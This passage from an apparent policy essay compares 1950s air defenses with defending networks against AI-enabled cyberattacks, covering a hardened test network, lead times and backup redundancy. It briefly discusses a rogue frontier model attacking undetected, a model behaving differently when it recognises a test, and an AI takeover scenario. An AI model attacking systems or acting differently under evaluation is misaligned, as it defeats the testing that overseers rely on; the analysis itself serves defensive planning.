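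His agency suggests judging each automated action partly by whether someone can reverse it. Temporarily disconnecting a suspicious computer is much safer to automate than deleting its files. For the same reason, SAC could launch bombers on a doubtful warning but not missiles, which it could not recall.

### The useful life of a hardened network

The useful period of a defense, which runs from its completion until the threat changes, can be calculated for Zero Energy. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it. Although it is a test range, it resembles what a careful company might build, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. The table compares it with the main part of the DEW Line:

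| Defense | Time to build | Event that ends the period | Useful period | Useful period ÷ time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEW Line | 3.5 years | R-7 enters service | 2.4 years | 0.7 |
| DEW Line | 3.5 years | Soviet Union has 36 ICBMs | 5.4 years | 1.5 |
| Zero Energy | 5 months | Attack by a frontier model without safeguards | None | 0 |
| Zero Energy | 5 months | Open-weight models reach the level of the Astra models | 6 to 7 months | 1.2 to 1.4 |

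The figure in the last row starts from the tests of November 2026 and assumes that the gap stays the same. Counting from the earlier release of GPT-6 Astra would give a lower figure. Against attackers with open-weight models, the network would last about as long, relative to its building time, as the DEW Line did. A short life is therefore not a decisive objection to a defense that is quick and cheap to build, as the DEW Line was compared with the rest of Bull's program.

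Defenders have little time to spare, though. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind frontier models, a defender who starts a five-month project on the day a frontier model shows a new ability would finish one or two months before open-weight models have it. With a four-month gap, the defender would finish a month late. Most organizations would also need longer than AISI, which built its network from nothing and had no customers to inconvenience. They would do better to start before the ability appears, which requires forecasts.

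The row with no useful period matters most for concerns about an uncontrolled AI system. Toner's buffer exists because defenders see an ability before attackers have it. If the attacker is the frontier model, there is no buffer, because the defenders have nothing more advanced to protect themselves with and may not learn of the model's abilities until it uses them.

### How far the 1950s resemble the present

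None of these writers compares AI with SAGE or the DEW Line, so the comparison rests on the history alone. It is strongest on lead times. In both cases the defenders had to commit money to a design while the attacker's methods were changing, and waiting for certainty would have left them with no defense.

The comparison is weaker for forecasting. Forecasts by RAND and General Bull's committee gave American officials roughly seven years' notice of a method of attack that everyone understood, and satellite photographs eventually corrected their exaggerated estimates of Soviet forces. AISI's expectations for Zero Energy were too low. Satellites cannot reveal a model's abilities, so defenders have to discover them by testing, and a model that recognized a test might behave differently in it.

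The Soviet Union started on missiles before the United States approved SAGE, so the 1950s also offer little evidence of a state changing its whole method of attack in response to a defense. The closest example is SAC, which changed its tactics after practicing against NORAD. Soviet crews could not practice this way, but an attacker with AI can often buy the same software as the defender and try thousands of attacks on a private copy. At the median cost in the Zero Energy tests, a thousand attempts would come to $168,000, about a fiftieth of the price of one B-52.

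Deterrence is another difference. The DEW Line was valuable chiefly because it protected SAC's ability to retaliate. Criminals who hide their identity are harder to threaten, and an AI system has no cities that retaliation could destroy. Warning of an AI system's attack would still help if someone could use the time to disconnect important systems or shut the attacker down. But without deterrence, defenders would have to rely much more on stopping attacks directly, which the air defenses of the 1950s did badly.

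AI can speed up the work of defenders as well as attackers, whereas an ICBM was of no use to the people building radar stations. If AI cut the time needed to write software from months to days, it might eliminate a delay like the one that held up SAGE's first sector. It would do less about problems like the construction freeze of 1957, the telephone rates or the disputes between commands. If Chismon is right, people and institutions also set the pace of much of cyber defense. The future MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast would be more dangerous if AI sped up research much more than it sped up decisions by those people and institutions.

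### Measures that do not depend on the method of attack

Planners who cannot predict the method of attack can still prepare for its effects. A company that keeps copies of its data can restore it whether the attacker used a stolen password or an unknown flaw. Toner's recovery plans and protective equipment have the same advantage, as did RAND's 1952 proposal for more bases and aircraft on alert. Bombers spread over many airfields were harder to destroy with any weapon, while a BOMARC battery could only shoot down aircraft. Of the defenses that missiles overtook, the ones that kept some value generally did not have to stop the attack itself.

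General measures can fail too, especially if the copies share a weakness. Suppose an organization has n backups, each with a chance p of being lost in an attack, and there is also a chance c that one common flaw exposes them all. Then

chance of losing every backup = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If each backup has a 50 percent chance of being lost and the backups share no flaw, five of them reduce the chance of losing everything to about 3 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a flaw that defeats them all, the chance of losing everything is 13 percent, and no number of further backups will bring it below 10. Fighters, BOMARC and Nike shared a weakness because they all depended on radar. Computers that run the same software share its flaws, and AI has become good at finding such flaws. Keeping some backups offline or on different systems would reduce the chance that one flaw defeats them all,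 which would help more than adding another identical copy.

These measures also cost money when nothing is wrong, so they are easy targets for cuts, as were the SAGE direction centers that were meant to back one another up. A company might keep its backups but never pay for an exercise to test whether it can restore them.

Recovery has limits that more spending cannot remove. Backups cannot make stolen information secret again, and protective masks do not stop crop disease. Recovery also takes time and people. Defenders should usually have enough of both after an attack by criminals using open-weight models, but in the attack that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, nobody would be left to restore anything.
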